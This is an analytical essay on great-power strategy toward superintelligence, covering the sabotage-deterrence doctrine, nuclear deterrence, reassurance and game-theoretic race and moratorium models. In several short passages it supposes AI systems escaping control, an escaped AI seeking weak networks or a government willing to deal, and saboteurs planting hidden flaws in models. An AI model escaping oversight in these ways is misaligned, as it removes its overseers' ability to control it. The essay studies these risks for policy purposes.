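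Arnold worries that the United States could misjudge China's progress in either direction. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and fail to act in time. High stakes make mistaken attacks more likely. Suppose that an attack always works but does the attacking government 1 unit of harm because of the risk of war, while a rival's success would do it 10 units of harm. Attacking then makes sense once the government puts the chance of an imminent breakthrough above 10%. If its estimates are accurate, nine in ten attacks made right at that threshold will be against a rival that was not about to make a breakthrough.

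Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, and that the transparency they recommend would reduce that danger. This is a good reply if governments would sabotage each other even without the doctrine. Otherwise, advising them to do so creates a new risk.

### Where is the red line?

AI research has no obvious point at which it becomes intolerable, whereas a nuclear strike is unmistakable. Delaney points out that even recursion comes in degrees, and that a leading state could add computing power in steps too small to seem worth a war. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone had time to respond.

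Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, according to most projections, that period would last months to years, and that rivals who could inspect each other's work could agree on an earlier line. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian pilots, who have to guess how far they can intrude before a NATO country shoots them down. If all else fails, a state can use a small act of sabotage to warn its rival that it has gone too far.

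The analogies are limited because a laboratory could hand its research over to AI systems without any outward sign, whereas everyone would notice if the power grid failed or a jet crossed a border, even if they disagreed about the right response. The difficulty of detecting when a rival has crossed a line is therefore a bigger problem than ambiguity about where the line is.

### Can sabotage work without starting a war?

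Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state might also move its projects into hardened underground sites or divide training runs among many places. Delaney replies that computing power is still highly concentrated, and that fortifying it would take time a rival could use to catch up. Saboteurs could also plant hidden flaws in a model, or merely claim to have done so, and make its owner afraid to rely on it militarily. Delaney also mentions that the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion could set AI development back by years, but such an attack would itself be an act of war.

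Rivals have less reason to bomb a project if they can easily sabotage it quietly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if laboratories became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on missile threats alone and become dangerously unstable. One policy Delaney lists for people who prefer MAIM to an American race is to forgo the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see projects and disrupt them. But weaker security also helps thieves, which conflicts with the aim in *Superintelligence Strategy* of stopping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading to terrorists.

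Rehman and colleagues think there is a more basic danger of escalation. A state that reached superintelligence before being attacked might be able to block any attack, so the leader has a reason to race ahead in secret and its rivals have a reason to strike early. With each side watching the other for ambiguous signs, they fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race itself creates the dangers critics blame on MAIM. Without agreed steps, they say, a country like Russia might see no option between doing nothing and starting a preventive war. The ladder gives it milder options, though it also makes the first step easier to take.

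Rehman and colleagues also object on moral and legal grounds, calling the threat to sabotage another country's research "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the state seeking total dominance has threatened the others first. They expect international norms to change as governments come to understand the stakes. Their self-defence argument is persuasive when a state really is seeking dominance, but much weaker when its intentions are unclear, as they usually would be.

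### What would show that sabotage deters?

The best evidence for this view would be documents or testimony showing that fear of sabotage led a government to give up or slow an AI project it wanted and could afford. A slowdown alone would prove little, since it might result from cost, technical failure or concern about safety. The absence of any bid for dominance would prove even less, since it might only mean that nobody was able to make one.

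The United States bombed Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, which suggests that earlier threats had not deterred Iran from whatever the Americans wanted to stop. The comparison with Iran is therefore not evidence that threats deter, though it does suggest that force can damage a programme. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them.

A first act of sabotage between major powers would be more informative, especially the victim's response. It would support MAIM if the victim negotiated limits or dropped the activity that had provoked the attack, and the critics if the victim moved its projects underground, spread them out and stopped talking. Earlier signs might include official warnings tied to specific AI activities, or war plans for disabling data centres. The first of Delaney's claims looks doubtful at present. According to Mazarr,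 most reports on Chinese official thinking find that experts there see AI as a gradual competition and do not expect a profound strategic disadvantage soon.

### Resilience instead of sabotage

Mazarr bases his own proposal on the expectation that superintelligence will emerge gradually, through many small advances, in some fields long before others, so that no single moment offers absolute power. On this view, the greater danger is an accumulation of separate harms, such as engineered pathogens, cyberattacks on infrastructure and systems that escape control. Sabotaging a rival's data centres would do little about most of these.

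He calls his strategy "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI and emerging risks, and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, it would make its society and AI infrastructure harder to disable by dispersing and defending data centres, strengthening cybersecurity and preparing essential services to work through disruption. It would also preserve its ability to retaliate, as the nuclear powers did during the Cold War.

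Mazarr's proposal removes the standing threat of attack, but it depends heavily on his being right that progress will be gradual. If one side came to expect a sudden leap, a promise not to interfere would be hard to keep, and hidden, dispersed data centres would look like preparation for that leap. Mazarr acknowledges that perceptions could change this way and that promises alone would not overcome distrust, and he relies on resilience to absorb the shock.

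*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also borrows from the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter military capabilities that an adversary gains from AI. The aim is for the country to "ride out" the transition to AGI whatever course it takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable, while Rideout aims to protect them, so a government could not fully pursue both. Rideout also gives up the extra time for safety research that successful sabotage might provide.

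### Can the leading state reassure its rivals?

A leader might instead try to convince its rivals that they have nothing to fear from its success. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that such trust is impossible, but Patell and Guest think it is very difficult to build in the worst case and perhaps achievable in more realistic ones.

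An aggressive state has an incentive to imitate a peaceful one until it is strong enough to attack. Suppose it would gain 50 by crushing its rival once it had a decisive advantage. If it spends 30 beforehand to demonstrate good intentions, it cannot recover that money. It ends up with 20 if it attacks and minus 30 if it holds back, so it still attacks. A penalty that applies only if it attacks can change its choice, but must be at least 50. A large enough penalty makes aggressive and peaceful leaders behave alike, so the rival does not need to know which kind it faces.

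Advanced AI makes such a penalty hard to arrange. The gain from dominance might be enormous, and an AI-driven economy might grow so fast that a fine that seems huge today would become trivial. Other countries might no longer be able to punish the leader. Intentions can also change, because elections bring in new officials and overwhelming power may tempt those already in office.

Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. Congress could demand a larger role in decisions about first strikes and covert action, and closer oversight of the most secret weapons programmes. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. None of these measures would be enough alone, and some could backfire. For example,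 a rival might infer from new rules for AI-derived weapons that such weapons were on the way.

Patell and Guest also consider more drastic ways for the United States to constrain itself. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. It could build weapons that fire only in response to aggression, or systems that automatically lock key military assets after an American first strike. But a state with a decisive advantage might retake the chips by force, fool the sensors, or secretly build weapons and AI systems without the restrictions. Rivals would need to verify that no such hidden systems existed, which is extremely hard. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such constraints today, and they are not sure it should.

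A more hopeful argument is that partial reassurance could be enough to keep the peace. China may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy the Chinese state. If China gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it, it would put the overall danger at 12.5%. Measures that lowered the last of these chances to 25% would halve the danger to about 6%, which might make a preventive war seem not worth the risk. If China expected to catch up eventually, American promises would only have to hold until then.

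## The view that no lead in AI would be decisive

A state that falls behind in AI has much less reason to start a desperate war if it can still destroy its rival's cities. Fearon, whose theory explains why declining states attack, expects it to keep that ability even if the rival builds superintelligence. He argues this in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, one of five essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

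Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state devastate another's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of the American population and a tiny economy, and would be almost helpless against a determined great power if it had neither nuclear weapons nor a powerful ally. Its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. America's wealth and thousands of extra warheads can't change that, and Fearon sees no reason why an AI-driven economic boom would. He compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which the weaker side can always bid by raising the risk of nuclear war, and may bid higher if it cares more about the dispute. This wouldn't guarantee peace, because AI could still help a state seize territory that its nuclear rival doesn't consider vital.

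A state could escape this vulnerability only by destroying nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons first, or by building a nearly perfect defence. Fearon complains that people who expect AI to make this possible often assume it can do anything the laws of physics allow. On that assumption no policy makes sense, including racing, since nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. He looks instead for limits on what AI could do. For example, if a general chooses a line of attack by flipping a coin in private, no intelligence can predict the choice before the order goes out. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the people who control nuclear weapons, but considers mass mind control fanciful.

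### Why hidden weapons are hard to destroy all at once

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described the physical obstacles to finding submarines. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and the ocean distorts it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that detects wakes on the surface. But the search area is tens of millions of square miles, underwater drones have limited endurance, and many of the sensors would have to be in waters where the rival could sabotage them. The rival can also play recordings of submarines underwater to create false targets.

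Mobile launchers, which are large trucks carrying missiles, look easier for AI to find. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. An attacker wouldn't need a launcher's exact position, because it could bombard the whole area where the launcher might be, and narrowing that area would reduce the number of warheads needed. But the countermeasures are cheap. The defender can cover roads with netting, build decoy trucks, drive faster, and move in short bursts at night or under cloud.

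The attacker has to solve all these problems at the same time. Suppose the rival has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, it will destroy all 110 only about a third of the time. At 99.9% it will succeed about 90% of the time, which leaves about a one in ten chance of retaliation, possibly from a submarine with as many as 200 warheads. The chances would not actually be independent, since a single mistake about decoys could spare dozens of launchers. The attacker also could not rehearse against the real targets, so it would have trouble knowing whether its chance of destroying each one was 99.9% or 90%.

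Cutting the rival's communications might not prevent retaliation. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 components, and some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may order the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. Even a temporary disruption might give the attacker time to hunt for submarines and launchers.

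Missile defence has to tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads in less than 30 minutes. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a smuggled bomb. Fearon also relays a suggestion that states worried about transparent oceans could move their missile submarines into large lakes, such as Baikal or Superior.

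All this makes a perfect first strike very unlikely, but a government might accept an imperfect one. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90% of a large arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining weapons would still be devastating. US policy has long aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. The case for continuity is much stronger if leaders agree with the academics.

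### From invention to military power

A laboratory breakthrough has no military effect until armed forces can use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal technology" and argue that even transformative effects will arrive slowly. The Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk by Narayanan, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), says the argument depends on separating AI methods from applications and adoption. Narayanan's slides on the same work, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an application. Early adoption might mean individuals using AI to create simple apps. Each step takes time, and a model's test scores don't show whether the products built on it are useful.

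Fearon applies similar reasoning to war. Even a brilliant AI-generated plan for drone swarms would still need factories, production processes and thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests. He suspects that the largest military gains will go to whichever state best reorganises its defence industry, and that may not be the state that builds AGI first. In the same volume, Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal what it can and put the technology to better use.

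Armed forces also have to trust a system before they will depend on it. Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, says the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems is a key obstacle to the American military adopting it. An algorithm that detects nuclear attacks has to learn from simulations because there are too few real attacks to learn from. An AI planning a disarming strike would have the same problem.

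Horowitz also argues that governments confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. Confidence in deterrence can therefore help preserve it, but a loss of confidence could increase the danger. His article is about AI systems built for specific tasks, so it offers limited reassurance about superintelligence. It appeared in a 2026 roundtable whose introduction, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, is more pessimistic, warning that new technologies may produce effects that once required nuclear weapons and that old assumptions about rationality and deterrence no longer hold.

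Slow adoption also hurts defenders. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. If AI found a weakness in the design, it is unclear whether any modification could fix it. The paper still argues that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, at the risk of a destabilising arms race.

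Winter-Levy therefore compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. Suppose a leading state needs three years to fill an ocean with sensors that can find submarines. A rival that sees the work begin and needs eighteen months to deploy decoys will have them ready in time. But if the leading state gains the same ability within weeks, by running a better program on data it already collects, the rival may not notice that its submarines have become vulnerable. Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that very fast AI progress could make such periods of vulnerability more dangerous, though they expect testing, bureaucracy and political caution to slow any attacker.

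### How long leads last

The Cold War offers some evidence that a long lead need not be decisive, and that a state with a decisive lead may choose not to use it. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, even though its survival might have depended on those submarines. But according to Winter-Levy, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal. The United States also had a nuclear monopoly for several years after 1945 and did not use it to attack the Soviet Union.

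Leads in AI are harder to interpret. Ferguson reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (June 2026) that the best model from the French company Mistral, which he calls the only real European AI company, ranked 114th on a public leaderboard. The ranking suggests that Europe is behind, but it does not show by how many months, and the models above Mistral's may differ only slightly.

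Comparisons between released American and Chinese models have similar limits, as do comparisons between closed models and open ones, which anyone can download. Both leave out unreleased systems, the number of copies each country has the chips to run, and what its armed forces can do with the models. Comparisons between closed and open models do, however, help in estimating the minimum capability a lagging state can expect to have, since it can always start from the best open model.

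Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts also expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. This is plausible for a finished model, which is a file that a spy can copy, but less so for the computing power needed to run millions of copies of it or to train its successor. A thief who gets last year's model also remains a year behind.

The limits on AI development may support either side of this debate. Ferguson lists the number of advanced chip factories and lithography machines (which print circuits onto chips), the supply of electricity, the elite engineers and data scientists who number only in the hundreds, and the investment of up to $9 trillion that capital markets would have to finance over five years. He doesn't estimate how much each of these slows progress. A shortage that affects everyone makes a sudden leap less likely, which supports the case for continuity. But if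 one country controls the scarce machines, it can use that control to keep its rival behind.

### Whether AI research could put a lead out of reach

The main reply to the continuity view is that past leads may be a poor guide to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research. Suppose two countries follow the same path, with one six months behind the other. If AI capability doubles every six months, the follower stays one doubling behind. Now suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The leader completes its fourth doubling after 11¼ months, before the follower has completed its first. The follower is still six months behind, but the gap in capability has grown from a factor of 2 to a factor of 16.

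Whether anything like this will happen depends on how much of AI research AI systems can do, and on whether something else then becomes the bottleneck. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes AI as relatively mature at helping with software but much less developed in other kinds of engineering. This could favour a feedback loop, since AI research consists largely of writing and testing software. Laboratories can also use their own systems immediately, without waiting for customers or military commanders to adopt them, so the argument that adoption is slow is much weaker for AI research than for armed forces.

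In the same volume as Fearon's essay, Miles Brundage writes that decisions by private developers already change the competitive balance within weeks or months, and he expects faster-than-human AI to speed up innovation further. He forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to absorb it. Ferguson quotes a forecast that AI able to work alone for weeks and solve novel problems will not arrive until about 2031.

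These forecasts disagree about timing and don't show that progress will feed on itself. Brundage's observation about companies fits either view, because fast progress can carry one developer ahead, but nobody holds a lead for long if the balance keeps changing within weeks. More code doesn't prove there is a feedback loop either, because researchers still need chips to run experiments. If a laboratory already uses all its chips, a million extra AI researchers would mostly propose experiments that it couldn't run. They might also find ways to learn more from each experiment, and how much more is probably the most important unknown.

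### What a large lead could buy

Pimpale accepts that meeting all the requirements of a disarming strike has so far been too expensive, but argues that AI could change this. He expects AI-assisted research to make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce by the mid-2030s. A country with a lead in AI could then afford a dense network of radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. If it could overcome each of its rival's countermeasures by outspending the rival, it would not need a clever technical solution to every one.

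His main example is missile defence. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can overwhelm the defence cheaply. The defender would have the advantage if interceptors cost $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, but that would require the price of interceptors to fall a hundredfold. He predicts a tenfold fall, which would only make them as expensive as missiles, and decoys would still be cheaper than either. A much richer state might be willing to pay that price, so even parity would worry its rival.

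The tenfold fall is itself uncertain. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American launch companies, which spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and 21% to 22% on administration and sales. The remaining 31% to 51% goes on production, including materials and physical labour as well as office work. If AI made everything except production free, costs would fall by only a factor of two or three. Pimpale partly answers this by pointing to the price of components. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because most of the price pays for design and testing.

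A surprise attack in peacetime might need fewer of these projects. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that most nuclear weapons normally sit at known silos, ports, airfields and garrisons. The attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea, then hit everything else before the victim could launch. This seriously weakens arguments that assume launchers are dispersed. But a state that saw its rival building the necessary satellites and interceptors could keep more of its forces dispersed. An attacker would also have to start a nuclear war without the pressure of a crisis, and Fearon doubts many leaders would think that worth the risk.

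### Acting on a false belief

Fearon could be right about the technology but wrong about the danger of war, because leaders may misjudge what AI can do. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close it is or what it can really do. A lagging state might wrongly fear a first strike, or a leading state might attack because it wrongly thinks it can disarm its rival. Horowitz says new technologies often go through a "hype period" in which people think they work better than they do, so such mistakes may be most likely while the systems are new.

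Sarah Kreps, whose essay opens the same volume, also thinks the greatest danger lies in the uncertain period before AGI arrives. She argues that a faster and more transparent race could be safer because it would shorten that period. Her argument seems to depend heavily on the transparency, because speed alone would give governments less time to check their beliefs about each other.

Winter-Levy warns that a state worried about its deterrent might drive its mobile launchers faster, communicate with its forces less often, or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. Each precaution makes retaliation harder to prevent but also makes an accident more likely. The case for continuity is therefore stronger as an argument against preventive war than as a reason to expect a calm rivalry.

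### Observations that would decide the matter

A country's ability to retaliate would look much weaker if a rival navy could follow all of its missile submarines for months, despite decoys and interference. The navy would want to keep this secret, so outsiders would probably have to rely on evidence from exercises against friendly submarines and from what other governments do. New delivery systems or larger arsenals would show that a government was worried, but the government could be mistaken.

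Costs are easier to observe. Pimpale's argument would gain strength if the total cost of interceptors, including launch and replacement, fell below that of the missiles and decoys they have to stop. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of its new radar network in 2028, according to Pimpale, and later satellites in the network will show whether AI makes them much cheaper and faster to build. The adoption argument would be much weaker if armed forces began turning new AI capabilities into reliable equipment in months instead of years.

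Evidence of a feedback loop would have to show that AI systems speed up research more as they improve, even when a laboratory's supply of chips stays the same. It would also have to show a widening gap between leading and following developers, including in their unreleased systems. If AI did most of the research and followers still caught up within months, that would be the strongest evidence for continuity.

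## The view that a shared danger gives rivals reason to hold back

A government may stay out of an AI race it expects to win if the winner's system would probably escape control. Its rival has the same reason to stay out, so the danger might put restraint in both governments' interest. Whether a shared threat leads to cooperation depends largely on how one side's precautions affect the other's safety and on what each side could gain by creating the danger.

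### Random threats and threats that seek out weakness

Social scientists have long claimed that groups cooperate against a common enemy, and usually explain this by changes in how people feel about each other. In *Cooperation and the common enemy effect*, De Jaegher and Hoyer (2012) show that purely selfish players might do the same. In their model, two defenders share a resource worth V, and each decides whether to give up C to protect its own side. One attack follows. It does no damage if it hits a protected side, but both defenders lose the whole resource if it hits an unprotected one.

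With V set at 10 and C at 6, one defender's expected payoffs are:

| | Both defend | Only this side defends | Only the other side defends | Neither defends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random attack** | 4 | −1 | 5 | 0 |
| **Attack on the weakest point** | 4 | −6 | 0 | 0 |

Natural threats strike at random. A defender that does nothing still has an even chance that the attack will hit the other, protected side, so it gets a payoff of 5 instead of 4 by leaving the work to its partner. If its partner does nothing, it also does better by doing nothing. The two sides' efforts add up, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma.

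An intelligent enemy attacks whichever side is unprotected. A defender that neglects its precautions is then certain to lose the resource, so it prefers to defend as long as its partner does. This is a stag hunt, and with these numbers each side should defend if it is more than 60% sure the other will. The enemy helps the defenders cooperate by punishing whoever shirks. The enemy would do better if it could commit to attacking at random.

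The result holds only if defence is expensive, the defenders have a lot in common to lose, and one side's precautions are a poor substitute for the other's. If C falls to 4, each side will protect itself against a random attack whatever the other does, but both may stay undefended against an intelligent enemy, because protecting only one side is useless. De Jaegher and Hoyer give the example of neighbours whose houses stand close together. Each might buy a cheap alarm against accidental fires, but nobody would want to be the only buyer if an arsonist were choosing houses without alarms.

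An accident in training an AI system resembles a random attack. Nobody knows which laboratory will have the accident, and each laboratory's precautions remove only part of the total risk. An AI system that has already escaped, and is searching for badly defended networks or a government willing to make a deal, is more like the intelligent enemy. Governments may not know which of these they face, but with the numbers above, cooperation is possible as long as the chance of facing an intelligent enemy is more than 20%.

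A self-replicating system could have a similar effect without any intelligence. A computer worm tries one machine after another, and the more copies it makes, the more likely one is to reach an unprotected machine. If the model has two random attacks instead of one, a side that relies on its partner's defences keeps the resource only a quarter of the time. It then gets 2.5 on average instead of the 4 it would get by defending, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. An organism that spread widely, as some biologists fear mirror bacteria might, could create the same incentive.

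However, unlike the defenders in this model, rival AI powers stand to gain from the threat itself, because the system that might destroy them is also the one they are competing for.

### When racing pays

An example with invented numbers shows how the prize and the danger interact. If both states pause, each gets 0. If there is a disaster, each loses 100, whoever caused it. If only one state races and nothing goes wrong, it gets 10 and the other gets −6. If both race and nothing goes wrong, each gets 2, the average of 10 and −6.

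The table gives one state's expected payoff at three levels of risk. The first percentage is the risk of disaster if only one state races, and the second is the risk if both do.

| Risk of disaster | Both pause | Only this state races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2% and 5%** | 0 | 0.98 × 10 − 2 = 7.8 | 0.95 × 2 − 5 = −3.1 | 0.98 × (−6) − 2 = −7.9 |
| **12% and 15%** | 0 | 0.88 × 10 − 12 = −3.2 | 0.85 × 2 − 15 = −13.3 | 0.88 × (−6) − 12 = −17.3 |
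| **12% and 25%** | 0 | 0.88 × 10 − 12 = −3.2 | 0.75 × 2 − 25 = −23.5 | 0.88 × (−6) − 12 = −17.3 |

At 2% and 5%, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause. At 12% and 15%, they face a stag hunt, in which each would rather pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. Each then does better by pausing if it is more than about 55% sure that the other will pause. At 12% and 25%, each does better by pausing even if its rival races.

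The danger makes racing against a paused rival unattractive once the risk of disaster exceeds about 9%. If the rival is already racing, the danger deters a state from joining only if joining would make disaster much more likely. For example, if the rival's race carries a 12% risk, a second racer would have to raise that to about 19%.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a general rule for when a shared danger makes restraint stable. The country that reaches AGI first gets A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either accelerates its programme at the expense of safety. If both develop AGI at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. Before subtracting c, a country therefore gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) by accelerating against a cautious rival.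 If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a stag hunt, and mutual restraint is stable. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, mutual restraint is stable when c is above 1.6.

In this model, however, both countries suffer the full harm, c, if either one accelerates. A second accelerating country adds no danger, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same, however large c is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

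They also consider a longer game in which AGI might arrive in any round. Countries can then be cautious for ordinary economic reasons, if careful development earns better returns in the meantime. But those returns matter less as AGI becomes more likely to arrive in the next round. So restraint would be hardest to sustain when AGI is close, if the prize for being first still outweighs the danger.

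### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the racers' premise that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this makes racing self-defeating.

If AI improved gradually, they argue, rivals could keep up or intervene before anyone gained a decisive advantage, so gaining one probably requires a sudden leap in capability. But a sudden leap would leave the least time to develop ways of controlling the system, and a system able to defeat the armed forces of great powers could defeat those of its maker. Rivals who understood this would have reason to attack the project or steal its results. If their spies succeeded, the lead would disappear, and if they failed, war would become more likely.

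A state that avoided war and kept control of the system would face another danger at home. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over other citizens that the state had over other countries, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman think a fast, secret American project would probably undermine the democracy it was supposed to protect.

They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", also called a stag hunt. This is a strong reply to anyone who takes the military power of superintelligence for granted while dismissing the difficulty of controlling it. But a government might still race, as one of their own examples shows. Suppose the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also believes that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will build one and then either lose control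 of it or dominate the United States. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, it will race, because it prefers a 10% chance of the worst outcome to a 20% chance.

An agreement could change that choice by reducing the 20% to less than 10%. The argument for restraint therefore depends on both the size of the danger and how an agreement changes each side's expectations about the other.

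The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* distinguishes between building nuclear weapons and using them. In its example, a country loses 1 by building them but can take 2 from its rival if it gets them first, so building is the better choice whatever the rival does. Using them against a rival that can retaliate is a different game, and nuclear powers have been able to arm themselves and still hold back. A superintelligence that nobody could control would remove the chance to build first and hold back later, because completing it might be enough to cause the disaster. Governments would have to hold back before it was completed, while the danger was still a prediction.

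### What could make a moratorium rational

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to calculate how bad a disaster must be before a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's own interests. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until developers can show it is safe.

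In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win has a value of 1, and C is how bad a disaster is on the same scale, so if C is 5, a disaster is five times as bad as a safe win is good. If the winner raced, the risk of disaster is 15%, and if it paused, there is none. Racing also makes a state faster, which in the main case raises its chance of beating an equally capable but paused rival from 50% to 82%.

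The model has four possible "worlds":

- In Preemption, both states race because they fear losing more than they fear disaster.
- In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to pause, as in a stag hunt.
- In Safe Harmony, disaster would be so costly that both pause.
- In Subversion, the leading state pauses but the weaker one races to overtake it.

For equally capable states, the paper's formulas give these boundaries:

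| | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Winner takes all, speed matters a lot** | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| **Winner takes all, speed matters less** | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| **Loser keeps 30% of the value of winning** | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

These thresholds are low if C includes human extinction, which most people would consider far more than nine times as bad as a geopolitical victory is good. A government that accepted the 15% estimate and the rest of the model would have little reason to race. The disagreement is therefore probably about the probability of disaster and whether a pause would prevent it.

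Subversion happens only when the gap between the states is large. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both behaved alike. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses while the weaker state races, which raises the weaker state's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A leader that pauses in the hope of setting an example could therefore give its rival a better chance of winning.

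The risk figure of 15% is a judgement based on surveys, in which many AI researchers put the chance of a disaster on this scale at 10% or more. If the risk is 5%, the formulas also imply a smaller gain in speed. Preemption between equal states then extends up to a C of 2.9, and Safe Harmony begins at 5.2. A lower risk therefore widens the range in which both states race, although it also makes each state more willing to pause while the other races.

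The model's definition of a pause is a more serious problem. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk. That is closer to a careful race with a guaranteed safe ending than to a ban. A real moratorium would delay the benefits, perhaps indefinitely, and might end before anyone knew how to control the technology. The paper also describes one of its variables as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the equations somebody always succeeds. The variable determines how much the winner depends on luck, so the finding that uncertainty favours pausing means only that a state gives up less by pausing when speed matters less.

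Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including the assumption that each state chooses only once. If states chose repeatedly, they expect a state would gain from pausing only until the benefit of more safety work fell below the benefit of moving first. They also expect a moratorium to be harder to sustain with more competitors.

Proponents of this view believe that governments are coming to see loss of control over AI as more harmful. They cite opinion polls, open letters, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and the declaration that 28 countries signed that year at Bletchley Park in Britain. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that any government would give up a lead in AI. Signing a declaration requires little of a government, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

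### A danger that comes either way

A shared danger restrains rivals less if governments think it will arrive whatever they do. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up their spending on AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe, when investors normally delay if an investment's outcome is extremely uncertain. In his model, catastrophe hits both rivals equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between moving first and letting the other do so, and rational rivals race.

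The worked example shows how this can happen. Suppose the rival is certain to race, and the risk of disaster is 12% whether or not the other state joins in. Joining raises that state's payoff from −6 to 2 if there is no disaster. The chance of that is 88%, so joining is worth 0.88 × 8, or about 7, whether a disaster would mean a loss of 100 or a million. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* likewise argues that no company would normally build a product with a 50% chance of exploding, but states might if the winner took everything and each feared that the other would build it first.

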